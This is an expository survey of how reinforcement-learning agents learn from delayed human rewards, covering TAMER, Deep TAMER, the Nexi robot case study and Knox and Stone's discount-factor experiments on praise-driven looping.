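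The conditions also made the trainers' job easier. They were instructed to drive the car themselves until they knew a good strategy, and to press the key immediately after the behaviour they were judging. A coloured bar on the car showed its current acceleration. A physical robot has no such bar, and *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, describes difficulties of this kind in using TAMER on one.

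### Giving each step its own label

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews methods for learning from feedback and distinguishes the 2009 rule, which multiplies the predictions by the credits, from one that multiplies the rewards by the credits. Under the second rule, each step gets its own label, which the program learns to predict. In the cup example, a single "no" gives labels of −0.25 for opening the gripper and −0.375 each for the push and for lowering the wrist.

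If several rewards come close together, their shares add up. Suppose the person repeats the "no" 0.15 seconds later. Each step is one place older, so the second "no" adds −0.25 for backing away and −0.375 each for opening the gripper and pushing the cup. The totals are −0.25 for backing away, −0.625 for opening the gripper, −0.75 for the push and −0.375 for lowering the wrist. The push gets the strongest label here, but with different timing a neighbouring step could have.

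In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) used summed labels in a study at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, trained agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Each key press counted as +1 or −1, so visitors could strengthen a judgment by pressing repeatedly. An agent trained by one of the researchers scored 120 points after 12 episodes, while a standard reinforcement-learning method needed about 500 episodes to reach that score. The standard method again learned from computed rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the credits.

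### Deep TAMER and the full reward for every step

A weighted sum of features works poorly when the state is an image with thousands of pixels. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) therefore used a deep neural network to predict the trainer's rewards, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The state was the last two screen images, 51,200 numbers in all. Before people gave any feedback, the researchers trained part of the network to compress these images to 100 numbers, using images from random play. Human feedback then had to train only the much smaller remaining part.

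They also changed how the program uses the credits. For every recent step with a credit above zero, Deep TAMER calculates a separate loss, which is the quantity it tries to make small:

loss = credit × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Each of these steps gets the full reward h as its label, and the credit only determines how much an error in predicting that label counts in training. The researchers assumed that delays were spread evenly between 0.2 and 4 seconds. The agent chose about 20 actions a second, so a single reward labelled about 76 steps, each with a credit of about 0.013.

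To compare this with the 2009 rule, take the arm, its 0.15-second steps and the shorter window again. If all predictions start at zero, both rules change them in the same proportions. The rules diverge once the program has learned something. Suppose it already predicts −1 for pushing the cup and 0 for everything else, and the person says "no" to the push again with the same timing. With α at 0.1, and leaving out a constant factor of 2, the predictions change as follows:

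| Step | Credit | 2009 TAMER rule | Deep TAMER rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the gripper | 0.25 | −0.016 | −0.025 |
| Pushing the cup | 0.375 | −0.023 | 0 |
| Lowering the wrist | 0.375 | −0.023 | −0.0375 |

Under the 2009 rule, the program's existing prediction for the push accounts for part of the criticism, so the predictions for its neighbours fall less than they did the first time. If the prediction for the push fell to about −2.67, it would account for all of this "no" (0.375 × −2.67 is −1), and the neighbours' predictions would fall no further. Deep TAMER compares each step's prediction with its label separately. The prediction for the push already matches its label, so it doesn't change, while the neighbours' predictions fall as much as they did the first time.

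If Deep TAMER fitted the same labels as closely as possible and stored a separate prediction for each case, every prediction would become an average of the rewards whose windows included that action, weighted by the credits. An action that didn't deserve criticism but had only ever occurred near criticised ones would end at −1, just as they would. The credits would change the final prediction only for actions that had received different rewards, such as praise at one time and criticism at another. The method therefore relies on good actions occurring often enough near praise. A neural network that learns for a few minutes won't reach this limit, but its predictions move towards it.

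Deep TAMER also reuses feedback. It stores each reward with all the steps that the reward labelled, then trains on each new reward when it arrives and on stored examples every 10 steps. People sent a reward about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network learned about 4 times from new feedback and 10 times from stored feedback. The network needs this reuse because a 15-minute session provides only about 1,000 rewards. Reuse also repeats mistakes, because a −1 given to a good action by accident stays among the training examples for the rest of the session.

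Warnell and colleagues suggested that separate losses better reflect the idea that a person's reward applies to individual actions. They did not test the new loss on its own.

### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

In Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for fifteen. After about 7 minutes of training, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average. By the end it had also passed a professional game tester's score, and 6 of the 9 agents played better than their trainers.

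The maximum score is 270. Several deep reinforcement-learning programs of the time scored between 35 and 70, even after days of training. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best method for the game, which learned from human demonstrations. This comparison covers only what programs could do in 2016 and 2017.

Nine trainers also used the 2009 version of TAMER with the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful in the time available. Warnell and colleagues thought this was probably because that version's linear model could not handle raw pixels. Deep TAMER differed from the 2009 version in its network, loss and reuse of feedback, so the comparison can't show which way of treating the neighbouring steps is better.

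### When the assumed delay is wrong

The Bowling trainers usually sent their rewards between 2 and 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging, because they were waiting to see how many pins fell. This does not fit well with the idea behind TAMER that an attentive trainer foresees an action's effects and judges it at once. Most of the delay in this game is the time the ball takes to reach the pins, which response-time experiments do not measure.

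In a small comparison by Warnell and colleagues, agents learned better when they assumed delays spread evenly between 0.28 and 4 seconds than when they assumed much shorter delays. Nine people trained the agents with the even distribution, and eight trained the others. The shorter delays followed a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which Knox and Stone had used as an illustration. It rises quickly to a peak and then tails off, with an average of 0.56 seconds.

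The gap arises because the gamma distribution puts less than 1 per cent of the credit between 2 and 4 seconds before the reward, when the throw and the spin usually happened, while the even distribution puts 54 per cent there. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small and different people trained the two sets of agents, but its direction is what the credit formula predicts.

The wide window probably did little harm in Bowling. Once the ball is rolling and has its spin, nothing the agent does can change the outcome, so many of the labels on those steps make no difference. On a robot arm, four seconds might cover a whole reach, including a bad approach and the correction that fixed it, and the program would give both the same label.

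Poole and Lee cite the Bowling comparison as evidence that the choice of distribution matters, and they say that which distribution works best is largely unexplored. Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, lists experiments on trainers' behaviour and on discounting among its main contributions, but no comparison of assumed delays.

With a simulated trainer, an experimenter knows the true delay and can make the learning program assume a different one. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) did this with two grid games in *DQN-TAMER*. In one, an agent had to get through an 8-by-8 maze, and the simulated trainer sent +1 for a move that brought it closer to the goal and −1 for any other. The signal arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The program assumed that all three delays were equally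 likely.

The researchers compared four learners:

- a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses Sophie's kind of learning with a neural network and received only the game's own rewards
- a DQN that added the trainer's signals to the game's rewards and ignored the delay
- Deep TAMER, which learned only from the trainer
- DQN-TAMER, which learned one set of predictions from the game and another from the trainer, added them when choosing an action, and gradually reduced the trainer's influence.

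Adding the trainer's signals to the reward made the ordinary DQN learn better when there were no delays, but this advantage disappeared when signals arrived late, even though the average delay was less than one step. Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, but in the maze results they describe, the feedback only stopped helping. DQN-TAMER did best overall and kept improving when the trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes.

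They concluded that a program can use delayed feedback even if it assumes the wrong delay probabilities. Their experiment supports this only for a small error, since the true delay averaged 0.8 steps and the assumed delay averaged 1. The assumed window also covered every possible delay, so each signal was credited to the move it was about, along with up to two others. They did not run DQN-TAMER with the correct probabilities, so we don't know how much even this small error hurt performance. DQN-TAMER also learned from the game's own rewards, which could correct mistakes in its use of the feedback. Poole and Lee add that simulated trainers may be a poor guide to real ones, because people praise more than they criticise and change their standards as the agent improves.

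The mismatch in Bowling was more serious because the short distribution nearly excluded the actions that people were judging. A window that is too wide gives some of the reward to steps the person wasn't judging, but varied feedback can partly correct that. If the window misses the judged action, that action gets almost no feedback, and collecting more feedback won't help. A designer who isn't sure how long people take to respond therefore has some reason to err on the side of a wider window, at least if the steps in it are fairly similar.

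### Rewards sent before the action

None of these distributions accounts for feedback that comes before the action it refers to, as when someone sees the arm line up with the cup and says "good" to encourage the grasp. Deep TAMER gives an action zero weight if the feedback came before the action started, and the 2009 rule has the same effect because it divides rewards only among steps that have already begun.

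As with Sophie, the program credits the early reward to what the robot has already done. This may do no harm here, since lining up with the cup was good. A warning is more troublesome. If the person says "no" because the arm seems about to close its gripper too soon, the program lowers the reward it predicts for a correct approach, and Deep TAMER will store that judgment and learn from it repeatedly.

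To prevent anticipatory rewards, Knox and Stone told the Mountain Car trainers not to give feedback for an anticipated action before it occurred. The results therefore come from people who were trying to reward only past actions, and they do not show how well TAMER would work with trainers who had not been given this instruction.

A designer could extend the delay distribution below zero, so that a reward also counted towards the action that followed it. The program would then have to wait for that action to finish learning from the reward, and every ordinary "good" would give some credit to whatever the robot did next. Alternatively, the agent could show trainers its action or what it intended to do. Knox and Stone, in their advice to people building TAMER agents, expected this to improve trainers' feedback.

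## The robot Nexi and the problem of seeing where an action begins

The coloured bar in the Mountain Car simulation showed trainers exactly when the car changed its action. The trainer of a physical robot has to judge this from the robot's movement, which may start some time after the program chooses the action. Knox and colleagues had this difficulty in their 2013 case study, which applied TAMER to Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels at MIT. Knox, one of the two designers of TAMER, did all the training.

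### Five behaviours and two buttons

Nexi responded to an object that the trainer could move around the room. Infrared cameras located the robot and the object. The program's state consisted of two numbers, the object's distance and direction relative to the robot. At each step, Nexi could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. Knox held a presentation remote with buttons for giving +1 or −1, switching learning on and off, and stopping the robot to prevent collisions.

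He taught Nexi five behaviours, each from scratch:

- **Go to:** turn to face the object, drive up to it and stop just in front of it.
- **Keep conversational distance:** approach the object but stop about 60 centimetres away, as two people talking might.
- **Look away:** turn until the object is directly behind, without driving forward.
- **Toy tantrum:** stay still while the object is close in front, and otherwise turn from side to side, like a child who wants a toy back.
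- **Magnetic control:** move as if the object repelled Nexi's back. Nexi drives forward if the object is behind the middle of its back, turns right if it is behind the left shoulder and left if it is behind the right one. Otherwise it stays still.

The learning program was the same for all five, and only the rewards and the way Knox moved the object differed. To predict the reward for an action, the program found the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken that action, shrank the rewards credited to the less similar ones towards zero, and then averaged all the rewards. The number of situations it used was the square root of the number of examples for that action, rounded down. With 25 examples it averaged five, so one misplaced −1 could lower a prediction by at most about 0.2. With three examples it used only the nearest one, so a single mistake could determine the prediction.

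### Movement that lags behind the command

When Nexi changed actions, its wheels took time to speed up or slow down. During that time, the program had already recorded the new action, but the trainer still saw the old one.

Suppose that Nexi is driving forward and the program commands a left turn at 0 seconds, but the turn becomes visible only at 0.6 seconds. At 0.5 seconds the trainer sees Nexi driving forward, approves, and presses the button at 0.9 seconds. The program assumes that all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, so it looks for the target between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds. According to its record, Nexi was turning left throughout that period. The turn gets all the credit, and the forward movement gets none. (These times are only an illustration, since Knox and colleagues do not report how long the lag was.)

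The trainer's delay here was 0.4 seconds, well within the program's assumed range. A better delay distribution would not have prevented the mistake, because the trainer saw the robot doing one action while the program had recorded another. Criticism can be assigned to the wrong action in the same way. If Nexi is driving in the wrong direction and the program has just commanded the turn that would correct it, a −1 meant for the driving will count against the turn.

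*Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021) describes a related mismatch when people choose a program's actions for it. People and computers work in time steps of different lengths, so what a person sees as one choice of action is hard to translate into the program's steps.

### Longer steps, repeated actions and an alarm

Knox and colleagues made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, so that the trainer could see an action for long enough to judge it. The following estimates assume that the lag is again 0.6 seconds and that Nexi changes its action at every step. They also assume that the trainer is equally likely to judge any moment of the visible movement, and that the trainer's delays follow the distribution used by the program. On average, 24 per cent of the credit meant for a 2.5-second turn would go to the next action, compared with 40 per cent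 for a 1.5-second action. If steps lasted only 0.6 seconds, 83 per cent of the credit would go to later actions.

Longer steps therefore reduced the error but did not remove it, and they made Nexi clumsier. At full speed, Nexi turned about 21 degrees or moved forward about 11 centimetres in one step. A bad choice normally lasted until the step ended, and the trainer had at most 40 steps a minute to judge, compared with about 400 in Mountain Car.

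The lag occurred only when the action changed, so the researchers also reduced the number of changes. When several actions had the same predicted reward, Nexi repeated the last one. At the start, every prediction was 0, so Nexi picked an action at random and repeated it until the trainer responded. This gave the trainer a clear target for the first rewards. However, Nexi also tried fewer actions early on, and it might have kept turning in circles while the trainer waited silently for something better.

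Another possible remedy is to treat each action as starting when the robot's movement changes. The sensors that measured the rotation of Nexi's wheels could have supplied that time, but Knox and colleagues describe no such correction. The program would also have needed a rule for how much the wheel speed must change before a person would recognise a turn.

Most of the failed sessions had a different cause. When the object left the cameras' range, the program kept using its last known position, and Knox did not notice. Suppose he was teaching "go to" and had moved the object out of range to the robot's left. The program would still place it straight ahead, so Nexi would drive forward and Knox would press −1. His criticism would be correct for what he saw, but the program would apply it to the right action in the wrong state and learn not to drive towards an object in front of it.

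The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. The trainer still had to notice the alarm, stop giving feedback and bring the object back into view.

A designer can also reduce such mismatches by limiting what the person sees. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Crick and others in which people controlled a robot to show it a task. Some watched a video feed of the robot's surroundings, and others saw only what the robot could perceive. The second group did the task worse, but the robot learned more from their examples.

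### Training times from a single expert

Knox and colleagues report the active time and the total time it took to teach each behaviour. Active time is the time the program spent learning, and total time also includes the periods when Knox had switched learning off.

| Behaviour | Active training time (minutes) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | 9.5 | 11.4 |
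| Look away | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | 7.3 | 16.4 |

"Go to" needed about as much active training as the other four behaviours combined. The most similar of the four, "keep conversational distance", took about a third as long as "go to". It uses the same turns and forward steps and differs mainly in where Nexi stops.

The training times don't show how much the alarm contributed to this improvement, because the researchers did not test it separately from other changes. Knox taught "go to" early on, and then the tracking problem held him up until the alarm was in place. After that, he taught the other four behaviours in consecutive sessions, but by then he also had another half day of practice and a training strategy that he thought was better. The times show even less about the effect of the longer steps, because the researchers give no times for training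 with shorter ones.

Knox also knew how the program divided rewards and that Nexi's movements lagged behind its commands, so he could time his button presses to suit. Trainers without this knowledge might have misdirected far more rewards. The case study shows that one expert could teach a physical robot several behaviours with the same program and only two reward buttons. It doesn't report how many sessions failed or how many rewards were misdirected, and Knox and his coauthors wrote that they would need many more trainers to find out how general the results were.

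### Judging an action before it happens

In 2012, the same researchers had presented a prototype that let the trainer judge an action before Nexi took it. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* compares this with watching a child walk towards a dangerous street. Most people would call out sharply before the child had done anything wrong, because they are reacting to what the child seems to intend. The researchers also had a practical reason, since Nexi took considerable time to get back to where it had been after a bad action.

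While Nexi carried out one action, it spoke the name of the next, such as "left". The trainer had two buttons for judging the current action and two more for judging the announced one. The program kept a second credit window for announcements that worked like TAMER's ordinary one. When the trainer pressed one of the new buttons, the program created a training example from the predicted next state, the action announced for that state, and the reward. It added this example to the same collection as those from completed actions.

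Suppose a trainer is teaching Nexi to face them, with the same steps and assumed delays as in the later case study. At 0 seconds Nexi starts to drive forward and says "left", which would turn it away from the trainer. At 0.9 seconds the trainer presses the negative button for announced actions. The program again matches the press to the period between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds, when the announced action was "left". The −1 therefore counts against turning left in the expected next state and does not affect driving forward. With only the ordinary buttons, it would have counted against driving forward.

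This feedback changes what the program predicts from then on, whereas the guidance in Sophie's Kitchen affected only the next choice. In principle, a robot could learn to avoid a harmful action without ever taking it. But to prevent the turn in this example, the program would have to update its predictions and choose again before the forward step ends at 1.5 seconds. The two-page paper does not explain how it would do so. If the trainer pressed the button too late, Nexi would make the turn anyway and could apply the lesson only next time.

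The method also relies on predicting the next state correctly. Nexi's state in this prototype depended on where the trainer was, and the trainer could walk away while Nexi was speaking. The program would then store a judgment about a situation that never arose. A trainer could also use the wrong pair of the four buttons, which would move the reward to a neighbouring action. The researchers hoped to replace the buttons with a program that could detect from the pitch and volume of a trainer's voice whether the trainer meant the current or the intended action. They also planned to have Nexi signal its intentions by moving its eyes, head and torso.

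They reported no results for training with announced intentions. They planned to compare it with ordinary TAMER, but a year later the case study still called the method preliminary, and no comparison seems to have followed. So nobody has shown that the announcements helped Nexi learn, or that trainers could keep the two kinds of judgment apart.

### Showing the trainer the learner's uncertainty

A learner can also show its trainer how sure it is about an action, as Sophie did by glancing at several objects. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tested whether such information leads to more and better feedback. They recruited 70 people to train TAMER agents to play Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days, and analysed the data from the 51 who took part properly. The researchers had assigned people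 at random to one of three versions of the game:

- 16 people saw only the game.
- 19 people also saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement.
- 16 people also saw a chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.

The program calculated its uncertainty from the three most similar situations in which the trainer had already given feedback:

uncertainty = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

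where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current situation to those three, starting with the nearest. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 3.2. If the trainer now gives feedback, the current situation itself becomes the nearest one, at a distance of 0. The distances are then 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. It falls by the same amount whether the trainer presses the button for praise or the one for criticism.

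People who saw the uncertainty chart gave 390 per cent more feedback than those who saw only the game, and people who saw the performance chart gave 165 per cent more. After training, the agents cleared these numbers of lines per game on average:

| What the trainer saw | Lines cleared per game |
|---|---|
| Game only | 926.5 |
| Game and uncertainty chart | 645.1 |
| Game and performance chart | 1,241.8 |

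The uncertainty group gave more feedback, but its agents played worse. Neither group's score differed significantly from the score of the group that saw only the game, so the study is better evidence about how much feedback people gave than about how well the agents learned.

Li and colleagues suspected that people had concentrated on lowering the uncertainty bars rather than improving the agent's play. Consistent with this, that group's feedback covered a wider range of board positions, including many that were probably of little use for learning. Trainers in the group who gave more focused feedback had better agents. If the explanation is right, some of the presses were responses to the chart, but the program recorded them as judgments of the latest placement.

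An earlier experiment tried to get more feedback from people by changing how the agent played. Whenever feedback became sparse, a TAMER agent deliberately chose actions it rated as worse. It received feedback more often than an ordinary TAMER agent but performed worse.

### Slowing down when the learner is unsure

In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) had the learner slow down when it was unsure, to give the trainer more time. They recruited 60 people online to train a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The program treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which task the trainer had in mind, and the dog acted on the most likely one.

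The program set the length of each step from H, the entropy of its beliefs about which action was best. Entropy is 0 when the program is certain of one action, and it rises as the probability spreads over more of them. The length of a step in seconds was

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

If the program gives one action a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, H is about 0.20 and the step lasts 0.57 seconds. If both have a probability of 0.5, H is about 0.69 and the step lasts 1.81 seconds.

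The researchers compared this adaptive dog with a fast one that always took 0.5 seconds per step and a slow one that always took 2 seconds. People trained the adaptive dog in significantly less time than the slow dog, with a similar number of actions. The adaptive dog needed significantly fewer actions than the fast dog and about the same amount of time. The share of tasks that people taught successfully did not differ significantly among the three dogs.

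People also gave feedback on a larger share of the adaptive dog's slow steps than of its fast ones. A longer step leaves more time to press a button, so this does not show that people understood slowness as a sign of doubt, and Peng and colleagues say they have no evidence either way. When the researchers explained the speed changes in advance, people gave more feedback, but the dog did not learn noticeably faster or more reliably.

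The lower limit of half a second is questionable. Peng and colleagues based it on Hockley's experiments, in which average response times ranged from about 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. Someone who starts judging a half-second step as it begins, and takes that long to respond, will press the button during the next step. *A Need for Speed* describes no credit window like TAMER's to allow for this delay, so the reward may be credited to the wrong step. As in Mountain Car, this mistake matters mainly when the action is about to change.

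A physical robot adds its own lag. With the 0.6-second lag in the earlier example, a half-second step would end before the trainer saw it begin. Peng and colleagues left physical robots for later work. Users might also resist a robot that varies its speed. Of the participants who had a preference, 73 per cent chose the dog that moved at a constant speed, mostly because they found it easier to predict or control.

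### Feedback on events that a person foresees

Nexi's prototype could accept feedback only on the next action, because that was all it announced. But people can look further ahead, and someone who sees a robot heading for a wall may press −1 several steps before it would hit. Poole and Lee call the problem of linking such a signal to the event the person foresees "future credit assignment". In their 2021 survey, they describe it as relatively unexplored, referring particularly to feedback that a program reads from brain activity.

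The brain produces a characteristic electrical signal about 200 milliseconds after a person notices an error. Its timing is fairly consistent, so it should be easier to trace to its cause than a button press. But researchers have also studied such signals when people foresee an error. If a program counts back 200 milliseconds from one of those, it will reach the moment the person foresaw the error, and it may punish whatever the robot was doing then.

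Poole and Lee ask whether such a signal should count as feedback or guidance. Guidance need only affect the next choice, as in Sophie's Kitchen, but to use the signal as feedback, the program must first work out which action would have caused the collision.

Recent work on anticipatory feedback mainly has a machine warning a person, rather than a person warning a machine. *TRAFA* (2026) describes a system that predicts where a person's movements are leading and intervenes before they make a mistake. *TanCRAFT* (2026) describes a similar system for assembly work, where a warning has to come early enough for the person to redirect a piece they are still moving. Both systems have to predict what a person is about to do, whereas a robot that receives an early −1 has to infer what the person thinks the robot is about to do. No published method from 2025 or 2026 appears to solve that second problem.

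The program could simulate its own next steps and apply the −1 to the one that leads to the collision. This would work only if the person had predicted the robot's behaviour correctly. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) mentions an earlier study by the same researchers in which people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent. A person may therefore give an early −1 for a collision that was never going to happen, and the simulation would then contain no step to apply it to.

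## Discounting experiments on whether a reward already counts the consequences

TAMER treats each reward as a person's judgment of an action and everything it will lead to, so the robot chooses the action that it predicts will earn the most reward now. But a person who says "good" as a robot arm turns its wrist towards a cup may be approving only the turn, and may intend to judge the grasp and the lift when they happen. In that case, the robot should add the later rewards to the first one. If each reward was instead meant to cover the consequences too, adding them up counts the same successful lift several times.

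A designer chooses between these readings by setting the discount factor γ to 0 for full verdicts or close to 1 for instalments. Knox and Stone noticed that designers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a program computes the reward, but projects with human trainers had mostly used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One project had used 0.99, but its learner chose an action every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its value. Knox and Stone tested the choice of γ in six experiments, collected in a 2015 article in *Artificial Intelligence*.

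### How praise can lead to endless circling

Suppose that a robot is five steps from its goal, that every step earns +1, and that the task ends at the goal. With γ at 0.99, going straight there is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

If the robot can instead walk in a circle and earn +1 a step forever, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. A robot that adds up praise will therefore never finish. A larger reward for the last step could change this, but it would have to be very large:

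| Discount factor | Value of circling forever | Value of finishing in five steps | Last reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.9 | 100 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a trainer whose button gives +1 would have to press it more than 100 times as the robot reached the goal to make finishing worth more than circling. With a factor of 1, the value of circling is unlimited, so no final reward is large enough. With a factor of 0, the trainer only has to approve of the right step more than the others.

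A loop can be worth more than finishing even if the trainer praises only part of it. Suppose the robot takes three steps towards the goal and earns +1 for each, then takes three steps back, for which the trainer gives one −1 and no other feedback. Repeating this forever is worth about 34 at a discount factor of 0.99, still seven times as much as finishing. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits.

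### Tasks that end at the goal

Trainers give enough praise to make these loops likely. Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers had still mostly praised them.

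In the first experiment, Knox and Stone gave a reinforcement-learning program the reward predictions that TAMER had learned from each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. The program used each set of predictions as its reward function for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ at 1, all 19 cars ended with the worst possible score, running out of time in every episode. With γ at 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars trained at 1 and saw each repeat roughly the same loop. These cars were collecting more predicted reward per episode than cars trained at 0, so the learning had worked. However, the trainers had been teaching an agent with a discount factor of 0, and might have rewarded a different learner differently.

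The second experiment dealt with this by having people train agents that used the discount factor under test. Participants recruited online taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, and each move lasted about 0.8 seconds. One key gave +1 and another −1, and people could press a key repeatedly to strengthen the signal. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

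The learning program, VI-TAMER, predicts the trainer's reward Ĥ(s, a) as TAMER does. It also knows where each move leads, so it can work out what the predicted rewards add up to along any route. For every cell s, it repeatedly calculates

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of the cell, s′ is the cell that move a leads to, and the maximum is over the four moves. This procedure is called value iteration. The program went through all 30 cells about 40 times during each move, so the robot's plan almost always matched the latest feedback. If the robot behaved badly, the likely cause was the combination of rewards and discount factor, rather than slow learning.

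After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1). Success fell as the discount factor rose. Robots trained at 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than those trained at 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p < 0.001). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but with groups this small, only a large difference would have been significant.

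The rewards learned from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Two thirds of the trainers gave more praise than criticism. Every trainer in the group with a discount factor of 0 did so, while most trainers in the 0.99 and 1 groups gave more criticism. In each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than those that did. One trainer in the 0.9 group said the robot seemed to respond only to the punishment key.

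Using only criticism would remove the loops. At −1 a step and a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth −100, while finishing in five steps is worth about −4.9. But the robot would then prefer whichever ending came soonest, even falling into a pit. Knox and Stone rejected this solution because it works only if every possible ending is good, and they wanted the trainer to decide which endings were good.

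### Tasks that continue after the goal

In the third experiment, they instead changed what happens at the goal. The robot still returned to the start after finding the water, but the program treated the return as part of one continuing task, so rewards from the next trip counted towards the moves of the previous one. If every step earns +1, repeating the five-step trip is now worth 100, the same as circling. If the trainer is silent or critical while the robot circles, the trips are worth more. Adding the same amount to every reward no longer changes which behaviour is best, so a trainer's tendency to praise should do much less harm.

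The experiment included 107 trainers, with 20 to 23 for each discount factor. Success rates were now similar at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, with the highest at 0.99. They were lower only at 1, a value that designers generally avoid for continuing tasks. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time people had successfully trained an agent that gave substantial weight to rewards many steps away.

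A high discount factor was therefore no better than 0 for the original task. To see whether it had other advantages, Knox and Stone ran two more tests on the robots that had learned to reach the water five times. They first started each robot from ten different cells that were not on the best route. Of the 19 robots trained at 0.99, 18 reached the water within 100 moves from all ten cells, and robots trained at lower discount factors succeeded less often. They then blocked the best route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at 0.99 found another route, as did one of 14 trained at 0.9 and one of 12 trained at 1. No robot trained at 0 or 0.7 did.

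The results suggest that robots trained with a discount factor of 0.99 had learned both where the goal was and which moves people approved of. The test from other starting cells is less conclusive than it looks, because robots trained with different factors may have visited those cells more or less often during training. Even at 0.99, about half the robots failed when the researchers blocked the route.

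### Why the method needed more work to scale

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every cell because there are only 30. A robot arm with a camera has far too many states for that, so a practical program has to update mainly the states the robot can soon reach. To test this approach, Knox and Stone replaced the full sweeps with a program that simulated 40-move paths from the robot's current cell and updated only the values along them. Both versions used a discount factor of 0.99 and the continuing task. The median robot first reached the water after 70 moves with full sweeps and after 250 with the local method.

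Praise again seems to have been part of the problem. All values started at 0, so once people had praised some moves near the start, the cells there had higher values than cells the program had never examined. The robot kept returning to them and stayed away from the cells near the water, where the trainer could have given the feedback that would have drawn it there. A designer could give unknown cells high starting values, but the robot might then explore so much that it seemed to ignore its trainer.

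A further experiment added a pit nearer to the start than the water. Full sweeps in the continuing task again gave the best results. But when the task ended at the water or the pit, robots that planned locally reached the water ten times more often than robots with full sweeps (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspected that the weaker planner had missed some of the loops. If so, better planning can make a robot worse at the task when its program is based on a wrong interpretation of the rewards.

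In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) tried to solve the local-planning problem by having the trainer first show the robot one route to the goal. The program estimated a reward function from that route, and the trainer then corrected it with ordinary feedback. In a similar 30-cell grid, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, robots learned the best route in three or four episodes with a demonstration and in five to eight without. But one of the researchers did all the training, and between 61 and 82 per cent of the feedback was negative. Criticism makes familiar cells look worse than unexplored ones, so this trainer's robots had less reason to linger near the start. The study doesn't show whether a demonstration would help a trainer who mostly praises.

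### Rewards as messages about the right action

Knox and Stone's trainers created loops, but this does not show how they expected the robot to use their rewards. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, using a task in which the two readings call for different rewards. People trained virtual dogs on a grid of three by three tiles. The dog started at the bottom left, and a path ran up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right. The other four tiles were garden, which the dog was supposed to avoid. After each move, people gave feedback on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 was a mild shock, −0.5 a scolding, 0 nothing, 0.5 praise and 1 treats.

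A teacher who marks each move as right or wrong creates a loop that earns positive total reward. The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. If the teacher praises (+0.5) the three moves along the path and the move out of the garden, and scolds (−0.5) the two moves in the garden, each lap earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1. A dog that adds up rewards would keep doing laps. A teacher who expected the dog to add up rewards would praise the early steps less or scold the garden moves more.

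In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, each made by a different dog. Their feedback for the loop added up to +1.20 on average and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Nearly all also thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they apparently didn't assume the scoldings would deter the dog.

In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The researchers had scripted its moves so that it seemed to learn the task, and on the last day it walked the loop. The average total was still positive, at +0.67, though only 24 of the 37 gave a positive total.

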